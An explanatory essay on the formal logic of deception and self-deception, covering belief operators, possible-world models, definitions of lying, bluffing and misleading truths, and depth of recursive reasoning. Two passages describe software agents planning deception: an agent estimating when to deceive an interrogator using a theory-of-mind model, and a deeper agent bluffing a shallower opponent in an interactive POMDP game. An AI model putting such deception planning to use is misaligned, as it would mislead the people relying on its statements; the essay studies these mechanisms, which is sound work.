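# Deception and self-deception as layers of belief, and what a perfectly informed observer would need to know

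## How beliefs about beliefs are written down

Deception usually means deliberately causing someone else to believe something false. In self-deception, the deceiver and the deceived seem to be the same person. Both differ from plain error mostly because they involve further beliefs, about what the listener thinks or about what one thinks oneself. The study of reasoning about belief is called doxastic logic (from the Greek for belief), and the closely related epistemic logic deals with knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the formal study of both began in earnest with G.H. von Wright in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) became its foundational text.

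An example makes the notation easier to learn. On Monday Ana tells Ben that a report will be ready by Friday, but on Friday it is not ready. Let p stand for the statement that the report will be ready by Friday. Then p is false, and Ben has believed it since Monday because he took Ana's word for it.

### Belief, desire and intention

People usually explain why someone said something by citing what the speaker wanted and what she believed. Donald Davidson gave this kind of explanation a definite form in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), he held that the reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and the belief that this action is of that kind. Ana, for example, names a day because she wants to reassure Ben and believes that naming one will reassure him.

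Davidson later saw that this account leaves out intentions that have not yet led to action. A person can intend to write a book review before she has opened the book, when there is no action for the desire and the belief to explain. Michael Bratman stressed that intention also involves a commitment that desire lacks. Ana may want both to work on the report on Thursday and to spend the day at the beach, but once she has made up her mind, she intends only one of them. Some philosophers, following Elizabeth Anscombe, deny that intention is a state of mind and hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it. Their view has trouble with cases such as intending not to be hit by a car on the walk home, where it is hard to name the action under way. Most work since Davidson treats intention as a mental state in its own right, and the notation does the same.

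For each of the three states there is a capital letter, with a subscript for the person who is in it:

- B_A p: Ana believes that p.
- D_A p: Ana desires that p.
- I_A p: Ana intends to bring it about that p.

The third line uses longer wording because people intend to do things, and "Ana intends that p" is barely English. Ben's subscript is B, and Clara, who appears later, has C. "Ben believes that p" is therefore written B_B p, where the first B means "believes" and the subscript means Ben. The notation also uses three signs from ordinary logic: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", and → for "if … then". The position of ¬ changes the meaning. B_A ¬p means that Ana believes the report will not be ready. ¬B_A p means only that she does not believe it will be, which is also true if she has no opinion.

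A person can easily have one of the three attitudes without the others. Ana can want the report to be ready without believing that it will be or intending to do anything about it. A person can also believe that an action will have some result without intending that result. Anscombe's example is a man who is paid to pump water into the cistern of a house and keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. He believes that the people in the house will be poisoned, but he need not intend or want to harm them. Similarly, I_A B_B p (Ana intends to bring it about that Ben believes p) can be true without B_A B_B p (Ana believes that Ben believes p), and vice versa.

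### The order of a belief

The last formula has one belief inside another. This is grammatical because any formula may follow an operator such as B_A, including one that already contains a belief operator. The order of a belief is the number of belief operators nested in it.

| Order | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| First | B_A p | Ana believes that the report will be ready by Friday. |
| Second | B_A B_B p | Ana believes that Ben believes it will be ready. |
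| Second | B_A B_A p | Ana believes that she herself believes it will be ready. |
| Third | B_A B_B B_A p | Ana believes that Ben believes that she believes it will be ready. |

A layer is the set of all Ana's beliefs of one order about one mind. Her second-order beliefs about Ben form one layer, and her second-order beliefs about herself form another. Much of the trouble with self-deception starts in the layer about herself, even though that layer can seem redundant because anyone who believes something would seem to know it.

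Modal depth, as defined in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015), measures how deeply operators are nested. A plain statement such as p has depth zero. Putting ¬ in front of a formula does not change its depth, joining two formulas with ∧ gives the depth of the deeper one, and each operator adds one to the depth of the formula it applies to. So if q is the statement that the data have arrived, B_A (q ∧ B_B p) has depth two, while B_A q ∧ B_B p has depth one, although both contain the same operators. The first formula describes a single belief of Ana's that is partly about Ben's mind, while the second describes two simple beliefs, one Ana's and one Ben's. Modal depth counts every operator, whereas the order of a belief counts only the Bs. B_A I_A p, Ana's belief that she intends to get the report done, is therefore a first-order belief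 about an intention, with a modal depth of two.

Two people can easily know the same fact and still be unsure what the other knows. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, a woman e-mails a man the date of a dinner. Once he has read the message, he knows the date and knows that she knows it. She does not yet know that he knows, because for all she can tell the message is still unread. He replies, and when she reads the reply she knows that he knows that she knows. But he cannot tell whether she has read it. Each message adds one more level of knowledge and leaves the next one open, whereas a phone call would leave no doubt at any level.

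### Possible worlds

Logicians give these formulas a precise meaning using possible worlds, where a world is one complete way that things might be. Hintikka described a state of mind by the worlds that fit it. Ana believes p if p is true in every world that fits what she believes; the textbook *Logic 2* calls these worlds "doxastically accessible". A diagram can show this with two boxes, each standing for a world. The left-hand box is the actual world, in which the report is late (¬p), and in the right-hand box it is on time (p). An arrow from one box to another means that somebody in the first world regards the second as a way things may be. Ana's arrow from the left-hand box loops back to it, so in the actual world she believes ¬p. Ben's arrow runs from the left-hand box to the right-hand one, so he believes p. In the right-hand box, both have arrows that loop back to that box. To evaluate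 a belief about a belief, one follows two arrows in turn. Starting in the left-hand box, Ana's arrow stays there and Ben's then leads to the right-hand box, where p is true, so B_A B_B p is true. Another step along Ana's arrow stays in the right-hand box, so B_A B_B B_A p is also true. The diagram therefore describes a lie that has worked, in which Ana believes the report will be late, believes that Ben expects it on time, and believes that he thinks she does too. It does not show her intention to deceive him.

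Ben's belief can be false because his arrow leads from the actual world to a different one. In a diagram of knowledge, every world would need an arrow back to itself, since nobody can know something false.

A person described in this way believes every logical consequence of her beliefs, because whatever follows logically from statements that are true in a world is also true in that world. *Logic 2* therefore reads B as "implicit" belief, which includes everything that follows from a person's beliefs, whether or not she has noticed it. In an example about knowledge from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, someone who knows today's date, the current day of the week and the rules of the calendar would also have to know what day of the week 26 July 5018 will be. This assumption is harmless for questions about dinner dates, but less so for questions about a person who avoids drawing a conclusion.

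### Three principles

So far nothing restricts where the arrows may go. Logicians usually impose three principles on belief.

Consistency is the principle that nobody believes both p and ¬p, written ¬(B_A p ∧ B_A ¬p). On the diagram, it means that every box has at least one of Ana's arrows leaving it. If a box had none, every statement would count as true in all the worlds her arrows reach from it, because there would be no such world in which it was false. Ana would then believe everything, so she could not hold contradictory beliefs about her report and stay sensible about everything else. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) treats consistency as equivalent to the principle that nobody believes the contradiction p ∧ ¬p. This equivalence depends on the closure under logical consequence just described, by which anyone who believes two statements separately also believes their conjunction.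 Anyone who thinks that a person can keep two opposed beliefs in separate compartments will have to give up that closure, at least for that person.

The other two principles concern beliefs about one's own beliefs:

- Positive introspection, B_A p → B_A B_A p: if Ana believes p, she believes that she believes it.
- Negative introspection, ¬B_A p → B_A ¬B_A p: if Ana does not believe p, she believes that she does not.

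The logic that combines all three principles is called KD45, after the traditional labels of its axioms. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* describes it as perhaps the dominant formal logic of belief. According to *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I*, logicians have typically used either KD45 or K45, which keeps both introspection principles but leaves out consistency.

The popularity of these axioms among logicians is weak evidence that they hold for people, and van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe all of them as idealisations. Their counterexample to positive introspection for knowledge is a pupil who cannot answer a question until the teacher has asked him a few more. Apparently he knew the answer but did not know that he knew it. They find negative introspection even more debatable. A reader who has never heard of a certain paradox does not know what it is, but before opening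 the book she may not have known that she did not know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic logic also treats negative introspection as controversial, and says it is used mainly in computer science and game theory, where theorists want agents who reason about their own information as fully as logic allows. Wolfgang Lenzen has objected even to positive introspection for belief, which Hintikka accepted.

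Negative introspection is somewhat easier to defend for belief than for knowledge. One argument against it for knowledge uses the example of a person whose misleading evidence makes her think she knows something false. She does not know it, and she does not know that she lacks this knowledge. *Logic 2* notes that the argument does not carry over to belief. Her false belief is still a belief, and nothing in the example suggests that she is wrong about having it.

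Together, the three principles rule out error about one's own beliefs and make the layers within a single mind redundant. As van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out, for a single agent with fully introspective knowledge, every formula with nested operators is equivalent to some formula without nesting. The same holds for belief under the three principles. If Ana satisfies them, B_A B_A p is equivalent to B_A p. Her beliefs about Ben's beliefs do not reduce in this way, because no principle connects what he believes with what she thinks he believes. The principles also do not cover desires and intentions, so even if Ana is never wrong about her own beliefs, she could still be wrong about what she wants.

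### Four Anas

Four different women could have spoken to Ben on Monday, in the same words and the same tone of voice.

The first is lying. She has seen that half the data are missing and believes the report will be late (B_A ¬p). She says Friday because she intends Ben to believe it will be on time (I_A B_B p). If he does, and also thinks she is sincere, the two-box diagram fits them exactly.

The second is honestly mistaken. The colleague who supplies the data has promised them for Wednesday and has never been late before, so Ana believes p on good grounds. She also intends Ben to believe p, which is why she tells him. The formula I_A B_B p is therefore true of both her and the liar and cannot distinguish them. They differ in what they believe about the report.

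The third deceives herself. Her colleague has written twice to warn of a delay, but Ana skimmed the first message and has not opened the second, because she badly wants the report to be ready (D_A p). If Ben pressed her, she would sincerely repeat that Friday is fine, but she has kept the weekend free. It is not obvious which formula fits her. Perhaps she simply believes that the report will be ready (B_A p), more because of her wishes than her evidence. Perhaps she believes that it will be late and also believes that she believes the opposite (B_A ¬p ∧ B_A B_A p). Or she may hold both B_A p and B_A ¬p. The standard principles exclude the second and third descriptions, so anyone who accepts either must reject at least one of those principles.

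When someone asks the fourth Ana for a date, she habitually names the day she would finish if nothing went wrong. She does not mean to mislead anybody and is not avoiding any unwelcome message; she hardly thinks about it. The habit persists because clients who hear an early date give her the work, while colleagues with more careful estimates lose it. On that Monday she may have believed p, or she may have had no view either way (¬B_A p ∧ ¬B_A ¬p). If she believed it, a list of her beliefs, desires and intentions at that moment might match the second Ana's exactly. To find the difference, an observer would have to examine years of promises and what they brought her.

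Clara works with both Ana and Ben. She knows what Ana said on Monday and that there was no report on Friday. Both facts are the same for all four women, and Clara wants to know which of them she is dealing with. She asks what Ana believes, wants and intends, what Ana thinks she believes, and how she came to be that way. She also asks how the late report harms Ana, since it may ruin one woman's reputation and leave another with more work than before.

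## What a deceiver must believe about the person deceived

Ana deceived Ben about the report in the case where she lied, but not in the case where she was honestly mistaken, although in both she told him the same thing and intended him to believe it. On the usual philosophical account, called the intentional definition, Ana deceives Ben if she intentionally causes him to have a false belief that she does not hold herself.

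### The four clauses

The clause about causing needs one more operator. E_A q means that Ana brings it about that q, and it is true only if q really does come about. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, a review of definitions of this kind, credits the operator to I. Pörn. With p again standing for the statement that the report will be ready by Friday, the clauses are:

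- ¬p ∧ B_B p: the report will not be ready by Friday, and Ben believes that it will.
- E_A B_B p: Ana brings it about that he believes this.
- I_A B_B p: she intends to bring it about that he believes this.
- ¬B_A p: she does not believe it herself.

Ana satisfies all four clauses when she lies. She also satisfies a stronger version of the last, B_A ¬p (she believes p is false), which many definitions require. When she is honestly mistaken, she fails only the clause about her own belief. When she names early dates out of habit, she fails the clause about intention, though some philosophers, including J. Adler, would say that deception does not require an intention.

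The first two clauses leave out some cases that may count as deception. Suppose Ben had assumed Friday before he spoke to Ana, and she said something that stopped him from checking. She would have sustained a false belief he already held. Or suppose he had no view and she hid the colleague's message from him, so that he never learned of the delay. R. Chisholm and T. Feehan counted both kinds of case as deception. Chiaki Sakama and Martin Caminada turned their scheme into eight formulas, which Heidenreich reproduces. In these, a person may start or go on believing something false, or lose or never acquire a true belief, and the deceiver may bring about each outcome by speaking or by keeping silent. Half of the formulas require only ¬B_B ¬p, that Ben does not believe the truth. Anyone who accepts those cases as deception has to drop the requirement that the deceived person hold a false belief.

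Causing the belief means supplying the evidence it rests on. In one of Heidenreich's examples, an estate agent dresses like an expert, but the customer thinks he is one only because a friend said so. The agent has therefore not deceived the customer, even if he wanted to. The evidence need not be a statement. *Beyond the Spell* (Icard and Fervari, 2024) analyses a conjuring trick called the French Drop, in which a magician gives spectators a false belief about a coin by pretending to pass it to her right hand while hiding it in her left.

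### A plan that runs through Ben's mind

Ana cannot put a belief into Ben's head directly. She has to do something and rely on his reaction to it. G. Meggle's definition of successful deception makes this explicit. If T_AB m means that Ana tells Ben that m, it reads:

I_A B_B p ∧ B_A ¬p ∧ T_AB m ∧ B_A (T_AB m → B_B p) ∧ (T_AB m → B_B p)

Ana believes p is false, intends Ben to believe it, and tells him m, which can be p itself, as on Monday, or a different statement. She believes, correctly, that if she tells him m, he will believe p. This second-order belief connects her words with her aim. If she had no idea how Ben would take the word "Friday", she could wish that he would believe p, but she could hardly intend to convince him by saying that word.

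Meggle's condition is probably too strong. A desperate liar may think that nobody is likely to believe her, and lie anyway. It seems enough that she does not rule out success.

Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe how a software agent called Donald plans to deceive another, Ivan, that is interrogating it. Before answering a question, Donald supposes that Ivan has accepted a certain answer, adds that answer to what it thinks Ivan already believes, and works out what Ivan would conclude. If this is the false conclusion Donald wants, it estimates the chance of success by multiplying its estimate of Ivan's trust by its confidence in its own model of Ivan's mind. If these are 0.8 and 0.9, the result is 0.72. A "reckless" deceiver goes ahead at 0.25 or above and a "cautious" one only at 0.75 or above, so a cautious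 Donald would not try. Sarkadi and colleagues treat the model of Ivan's mind as a precondition of deception, so they would not say that Donald had deceived Ivan if Ivan drew the false conclusion from something Donald did at random.

### What Ben must think Ana believes

Ben has not seen the report. He expects it on Friday because Ana said so and he thinks she believes it. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) states the assumption behind this, that whoever tells someone that p also communicates that she believes p, as T_AB p → T_AB B_A p (with a different letter for the operator). Ana's lie therefore has to give Ben a false belief about her as well as one about the report. The logician Andrew Jones, in the abstract for King's College London's *The Logic of Self-Deception* (2013), quotes Montaigne on people who "make the world believe that they believe what they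 do not believe".

To conceal the lie, Ana must expect Ben to think she is sincere. That expectation is a third-order belief, B_A B_B B_A p. If she expected him to see that she believed the opposite, she could not count on her word to convince him. The notation allows endless further nesting, but people only have the patience to follow it so far.

A deceiver may want only to cause a false belief about what the deceiver believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) describes a crime boss, Maximilian, who suspects his henchman Alessandro of being a police informant. Maximilian tells him, "There are no informants in my organization." He does not expect Alessandro to believe this, since an informant would know it was false. He wants Alessandro to believe that Maximilian believes it. If p is the statement about informants and M is Maximilian,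 the intentional definition fits the case once B_M p replaces p throughout. Maximilian intends to cause the false belief that he believes p, and he does not believe that he believes p. B. O'Neill's analysis of lying has the same form, which in Ana's case is I_A B_B B_A p ∧ B_A ¬B_A p. Heidenreich objects that it omits the intention that Ben believe p itself. This objection seems right for the lie on Monday, since Ana cares what Ben thinks about the report.

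Deception that does not rely on anyone's word does not require the third-order belief. A magician's spectators think the coin is in her right hand because they seem to have seen it go there, regardless of what they think she believes.

### Lie, mistake or joke

On Friday Ben finds that there is no report. He now believes ¬p, but to judge whether Ana lied he also needs a belief about what she believed on Monday. He will take her statement for a lie if he thinks she believed the report would be late (B_B B_A ¬p), and for a mistake if he thinks she believed it would be on time (B_B B_A p). Often a hearer has no prior belief about what the speaker believed, and then he can only guess.

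Ben also has to consider whether Ana was joking. Suppose that on Monday they had just read a message from the colleague, asking for another month, and Ana said, "Friday, without fail." She believed ¬p and said p, as a liar does, but she expected Ben to know what she really thought. Her third-order belief was B_A B_B B_A ¬p, where a liar's would be B_A B_B B_A p. To recognise the joke, Ben must believe that she believes ¬p, which rules out a mistake, and that she expects him to know this, which rules out a lie. The second belief is B_B B_A B_B B_A ¬p, which is fourth-order.

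Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, points out that a hearer with ordinary, fallible beliefs cannot tell for certain whether a speaker is lying or mistaken, but a hearer with enough knowledge can. In his example, a riddle, Anne and Bill each hear a whispered natural number, and both know that the two numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne says, "I know your number." Bill reasons that she must have 2 or 4. With 2 she could not tell whether he had 1 or 3, and with 4 she could not tell whether he had 3 or 5, so she cannot know his number. She cannot be mistaken, because they both know the rules, so she must be lying. The lie was worth trying because, for all Anne knew, Bill had 1, and then he would have believed her and wrongly concluded that she had 0.

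### A lie as a change to the hearer's worlds

The formulas so far describe the situation after Ana has spoken. In dynamic epistemic logic, which covers changes in what people know and believe, the lie itself is an operation that turns one diagram of possible worlds into another.

The model of Monday morning, before the conversation, has two boxes. The left box is the actual world, where the report is late (¬p), and the right box is a world where it is on time (p). Ana knows the state of the report in either case, so her only arrow from each box loops back to it. Ben doesn't know, so he has arrows from each box to both boxes. In the left box, Ana believes that the report is late (B_A ¬p), which is van Ditmarsch's only precondition for a lie that p.

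When Ana lies, her own arrows stay as they are. Ben keeps an arrow only if it leads to a world in which Ana believes p. The only such world is the right-hand box, so he loses the two arrows that lead to the left-hand box and keeps the two that lead to the right-hand one. In symbols, if R_B is the set of Ben's arrows, W the set of worlds and ⟦B_A p⟧ the set of worlds in which Ana believes p, his new arrows are

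R′_B = R_B ∩ (W × ⟦B_A p⟧)

The result is the diagram of a successful lie from the previous section, in which Ben believes p and believes that Ana does too.

Ben's arrows change in the same way whether Ana lies, sincerely tells him p, or says p without having any opinion, because a trusting hearer like Ben treats every announcement as sincere. Only the precondition differs: B_A p for a truthful announcement (one the speaker believes), B_A ¬p for a lie, and neither for what van Ditmarsch calls a bluff. The rule leaves the speaker's own arrows unchanged. If it also removed Ana's arrows to worlds where she does not believe p, she would lose her only arrow from the actual world when she lies, and with no arrows left she would believe everything.

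The same thing happens to Ben if he already believes that the report will be late. His only arrow from the actual world then leads back to that world, and the lie removes the arrow. Van Ditmarsch describes two ways to avoid this. Ben can ignore an announcement that contradicts what he believes, or he can give up the old belief and accept the new one. Which one fits depends on the hearer, so it helps a liar to know beforehand how the hearer will respond.

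### Lies, bluffs and misleading truths

Van Ditmarsch deliberately leaves intention out of his logic, so an actress who says Ana's line on a stage also meets its precondition for a lie. Sakama and colleagues include intention in their logic, along with belief and communication. They assume that whoever intends something believes that she intends it, so nobody in this logic could mean to deceive without believing that she meant to.

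The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it to be true. According to Viebahn, in *What does it take to tell a lie?*, philosophers widely agree that a liar asserts something she disbelieves, but they still disagree about whether she must also intend to deceive. The table includes the intention, so I_A B_B p is true in every row. The formulas follow Heidenreich's review, with the operators renamed.

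| Act | What Ana does | What she believes |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | T_AB p | B_A ¬p |
| Bluffing | T_AB p | ¬B_A p ∧ ¬B_A ¬p |
| Withholding information | ¬T_AB ¬p | B_A ¬p |
| Misleading by a truth | T_AB m | B_A m ∧ B_A ¬p, and that Ben will infer p from m |

Sakama and colleagues use "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term, for what the table calls bluffing. But in Frankfurt's sense, a speaker can bullshit without intending anyone to believe what he says. A consultant paid more for a longer report may fill pages with claims he has no opinion about, and not care whether anyone believes them so long as he looks knowledgeable.

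Misleading by a truth demands the most detailed view of the hearer. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. He has, but she also went out with him the night before. Ana could do the same to Ben by telling him that her colleague promised the data for Wednesday (m), and not mentioning that he has since written to say they will be late. For this to work she needs two beliefs about how Ben reasons:

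- B_A B_B (m ∧ ¬B_B ¬p → p): she believes that he accepts the inference from m to p, unless he already believes ¬p.
- B_A ¬B_B ¬p: she believes that he does not already believe ¬p.

A liar only needs to expect that Ben will believe what she tells him. In this case, Ana also has to know what he will conclude from it.

Andrew Jones and B. Firozabadi base their account of deception on signals and conventions instead of statements. Suppose that in Ana's office a green marker on the project board means, by convention, that a report is on schedule. In their formula, the deceiver does not believe p (here, that the report is on schedule) but causes the other person to believe she has given the signal. Because of the convention, he concludes that p. Ana would not have to move the marker, as long as Ben believed she had. The formula does not require intention, so it would also apply if she knocked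 the marker onto green without noticing and Ben took it for her signal.

### The dangerous bridge

In *The Peculiar Effects of Love and Desire*, van Fraassen (1985) describes someone who persuades another person that a bridge is safe. The bridge is dangerous, but the speaker does not know this and has no evidence that it is probably unsafe. He simply thinks it would be very good for him if the other person believed it was safe. Van Fraassen has no doubt that this is deception.

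Suppose Ana, the speaker, has no opinion on p, which now means that the bridge is safe. The strong clause about her belief, B_A ¬p, then fails. The usual repair, which Jones and Firozabadi adopt, is to require only the weak clause, ¬B_A p, and the case then counts as a successful bluff. But the weak clause also covers people who do not seem to deceive anyone. A debater with no view on a question may set out all the evidence fairly, hoping to win the audience over to the side she was given. If that side is wrong, she meets all four clauses.

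Van Fraassen himself requires that the deceiver be culpable of persuading by "epistemically unfair means". This excludes the debater and probably covers Ana, if she vouches for the bridge as though she knew something about it. It also covers cases that the weak clause excludes. Suppose Ana believed that the bridge was safe and forged an inspection certificate to convince Ben. ¬B_A p would be false, but her means would be as unfair as before. But fairness is not a belief, a desire or an intention. If deception depends on it, a complete list of what Ana and Ben believe and intend will not settle whether she deceived him, and Clara will also need a standard of fair persuasion.

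A defender of the strong clause can instead argue that the deception concerns Ana's beliefs. By vouching for the bridge, Ana leads Ben to believe that she believes it is safe. She does not believe it is safe, and if she satisfies negative introspection, she believes that she does not. So she has deceived him about her own mind, even by the strictest version of the definition. This is correct, but it does not explain how she deceived him about the safety of the bridge.

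### The double bluff

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an old joke in which two men meet on a train from Moscow. Trofim asks Pavel where he is going, and Pavel says to Pinsk. Trofim replies that Pavel is a liar, because he is going to Pinsk but said so to make Trofim think he is going to Minsk.

If Trofim is right about the plan, Pavel has told the truth in order to deceive. He has not lied, because he believed his statement. The definition of lying also assumes that a speaker wants the hearer to believe what he says, and here Pavel does not. The formula for misleading by a truth does not cover the plan either, because in its full form the speaker also intends the hearer to believe the true statement m, and Pavel wants Trofim to reject it. Meggle's formula does cover the plan, because it requires only that Pavel say something, expect it to produce the false belief, and be right,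 not that Trofim accept the words. In the joke Pavel is wrong about Trofim, so the deception fails.

A double bluff also reverses the third-order belief. If p is "Pavel is going to Pinsk", Pavel must expect Trofim to believe that Pavel believes ¬p, because he needs Trofim to think him insincere. The ironic Ana had a belief of the same form, but unlike Pavel she did believe ¬p, so the belief she expected Ben to have about her was true. The hearer in van Ditmarsch's model could never fall for a double bluff, because he takes every speaker to be sincere. Ivan, the interrogator in Sarkadi and colleagues' model, could fall for one. When its trust in Donald is low, it believes the opposite of whatever Donald answers, so a deceiver that knew this could mislead it with a true answer.

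### The failed lie

Sophie tells Nicole that she got no homework today. Sophie believes this is false and wants Nicole to believe it, but Nicole does not believe her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which gives this example, counts it as a lie because whether someone lies does not depend on how credulous the listener is. It is not deception, because Sophie has not caused Nicole to believe anything false.

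Defenders of the intentional definition keep it unchanged and distinguish deceiving, which requires success, from lying, which does not. Firozabadi and his co-authors also tried replacing E_A with a weaker operator, meaning only that Ana attempts to bring something about. The clause about causing would then fit Sophie, but Heidenreich rejects the resulting formulas as definitions of deception because they leave out success.

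A lie can fail to deceive because it turns out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade Gris is hiding in the cemetery. He believes that Gris is with his cousins, but Gris is in fact in the cemetery, where the guards find him. Deceiving someone about a fact requires that they end up with a false belief about it, so Ibbieta lied but did not deceive his interrogators about where Gris was. If they thought he was sincere, he still deceived them about what he himself believed.

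## How many levels of belief about belief are needed

To conceal her lie, Ana had to expect Ben to think she was sincere. Ben could then wonder whether she was counting on that, and Ana could anticipate that he would wonder. Game theorists face the same regress whenever each player's best move depends on what the other expects. They either represent the whole infinite series of beliefs as a single object, called a type, or cut the series off after a few steps.

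### Types

John Harsanyi introduced types in 1967 for games in which the players do not know everything about each other. A type describes what a player wants and what she believes about the state of the world and the other player's type. Since the other player's type includes his beliefs, nobody has to write out separately what she believes about his beliefs about hers.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have two possible types:

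- Late Ana is certain that the report will be late. She gives a probability of 0.9 to Ben being trusting and 0.1 to his being wary.
- On-time Ana is certain that the report will be on time, and has the same view of Ben.
- Trusting Ben gives 0.9 to the report being on time and Ana being on-time Ana, and 0.1 to the report being late and Ana being late Ana.
- Wary Ben gives each of those two combinations 0.5.

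These four lines determine beliefs of every order. If Ana is late Ana, she gives p (the report will be ready by Friday) a probability of 0. Her second-order belief is a 0.9 probability that Ben gives p 0.9 and a 0.1 probability that he gives it 0.5. To find her third-order belief, we look up what each type of Ben believes about her. She gives a probability of 0.9 to his being 90% sure that she is certain of p. Each further order requires looking at the list once more. The types refer to each other much as the boxes did in the diagrams of possible worlds, with probabilities in place of arrows.

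Harsanyi's device left open whether types could capture every possible state of mind. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that they can, given some mathematical conditions on the set of states. They started from the hierarchies themselves. A first-order belief is a probability distribution over states of the world, a second-order belief is a distribution over states and the other player's first-order beliefs, and so on. The orders have to agree with each other, so that if Ana's second-order belief implies a 30% chance of a delay, her first-order belief does too. Mertens and Zamir proved that each such hierarchy is equivalent to a single probability distribution over states of the world and the other player's hierarchies. If S is the set of states, T the set of hierarchies and Δ(X) the set of probability distributions over X, the result is

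T ≅ Δ(S × T)

Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel gave a simpler construction in 1993. They required each player's beliefs to be coherent in this sense, and each player to be certain that the other's beliefs are coherent, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. The theorem shows that the idea of a mind with beliefs of every order is consistent, but not that anyone has such a mind.

### Stopping at a finite depth

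An agent that has to plan its actions cannot easily work with an infinite hierarchy. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, start from a standard model of planning under uncertainty, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, an agent never sees the state of the world directly, so it keeps a probability for each possible state and revises these after every observation. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP adds the other agent to the state, including what that agent believes and wants. If the nesting has no limit, an agent can only approximate the best plan. They therefore also define versions with finite nesting, which *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) describes as the computable counterparts of the general model. With IS_k for what an agent at level k has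 beliefs about, and M_k for the possible models of the other agent at level k, the definition is

IS_0 = S and IS_k = S × M_(k−1)

An agent at level 0 has beliefs only about the world. An agent at level 1 also has beliefs about an agent at level 0, and so on. A model of the other agent can also be "subintentional", meaning it leaves out beliefs and desires. In the simplest such model, the other agent chooses each action equally often.

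Economists use a similar cut-off in cognitive-hierarchy models, which Colin Camerer and his colleagues proposed in 2004. Each player in these models expects the others to reason at a mixture of depths, in proportions that follow a Poisson distribution, rather than all reasoning exactly one step less than the player does. According to *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022), an average depth of 1.5 steps describes people well in games designed to measure depth of reasoning.

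### A bluff at three depths

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) adapts a game of Zamir's in which a player can gain by deceiving the other. A fair coin picks one of two games, which Ana and Ben then play for twelve rounds. Only Ana knows which game it is. In each round she chooses a row and he chooses a column at the same time. They see each other's choices after every round, but learn their winnings only at the end. The table gives Ana's winnings, which are Ben's losses.

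| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Alon and colleagues count depth from −1, the depth of a player who does not model the other player. At that depth, Ana treats the three columns as equally likely. In Game 1, the top row is then worth 2 on average and the bottom row 2/3, so she plays top. In Game 2, the bottom row has the higher average, so she plays bottom. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that Ben expects her to play the row she planned nine times in ten and the other row once.

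**Depth 0.** Ben assumes that Ana is the player just described. Before the first round he gives each game 0.5, and his safest column is right, where he expects to lose 1.6 instead of 2. If he then sees her play top, the probability of Game 1 becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

He would now lose 3.6 on average by playing left, 1.6 by playing right and only 0.4 by playing middle, so he plays middle. If Ana is at depth −1 and the game is Game 1, he has judged her correctly, and from then on neither wins anything.

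**Depth 1.** Ana knows that Ben reasons in this way. In Game 1 she opens with the bottom row, which loses her 2 points against right, whereas top would have won her 2. But Ben then gives Game 1 a probability of only 0.1 and switches to left, which earns her 4 in every remaining round. If she keeps playing bottom, his probability for Game 1 falls to about 0.01 after the second round. Over twelve rounds the bluff earns her 42 points, compared with 2 for honest play. This puts her 7 points a round ahead of Ben, which matches the average gap in Alon and colleagues' simulations.

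**At depth 2**, Ben expects Ana to bluff. When he sees the bottom row, he makes the same calculation with the games swapped and gives Game 1 a probability of 0.9. If she repeats the bottom row, playing right wins him 1.6 on average, and he loses on average with either of the other columns. In Game 1, he actually wins 2 each time. Ana, at depth 1, has no model of Ben in which he would choose right on purpose, so she attributes his choice to chance and keeps bluffing.

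The two Bens apply the same rule of probability to the same move, but they draw opposite conclusions because they start from different models of Ana. Depth also does not quite match the order of a belief. Even at depth 0, Ben believes that Ana knows which game it is, but Alon and colleagues treat her knowledge as a fixed trait, so this belief adds nothing to his depth.

### Can a shallow reasoner understand a deeper one?

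Alon and colleagues state that players at a lower depth are formally incapable of inferring correctly what deeper players intend. The argument has three premises:

- A reasoner has a fixed, finite depth k.
- His models of other people stop at depth k − 1.
- He explains whatever he sees by dividing probability among those models.

A person at depth k + 1 is not among his models, so he gives her true type a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Alon and colleagues support the second premise by arguing that to model someone deeper, he would have to model himself from her point of view, which leads to the paradox of self-reference.

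The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises mostly describe the models. In Mertens and Zamir's construction, every type has beliefs about types that have beliefs about it, and no contradiction results. Beliefs that refer back to the believer therefore do not cause the trouble on their own, and it must come from the cut-off. A 2024 preprint of the same work, *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues), called the limit a property of the recursive structure, while the 2026 version introduces it as a prediction of k-level models. Both versions say that the limit appears in all recursive frameworks.

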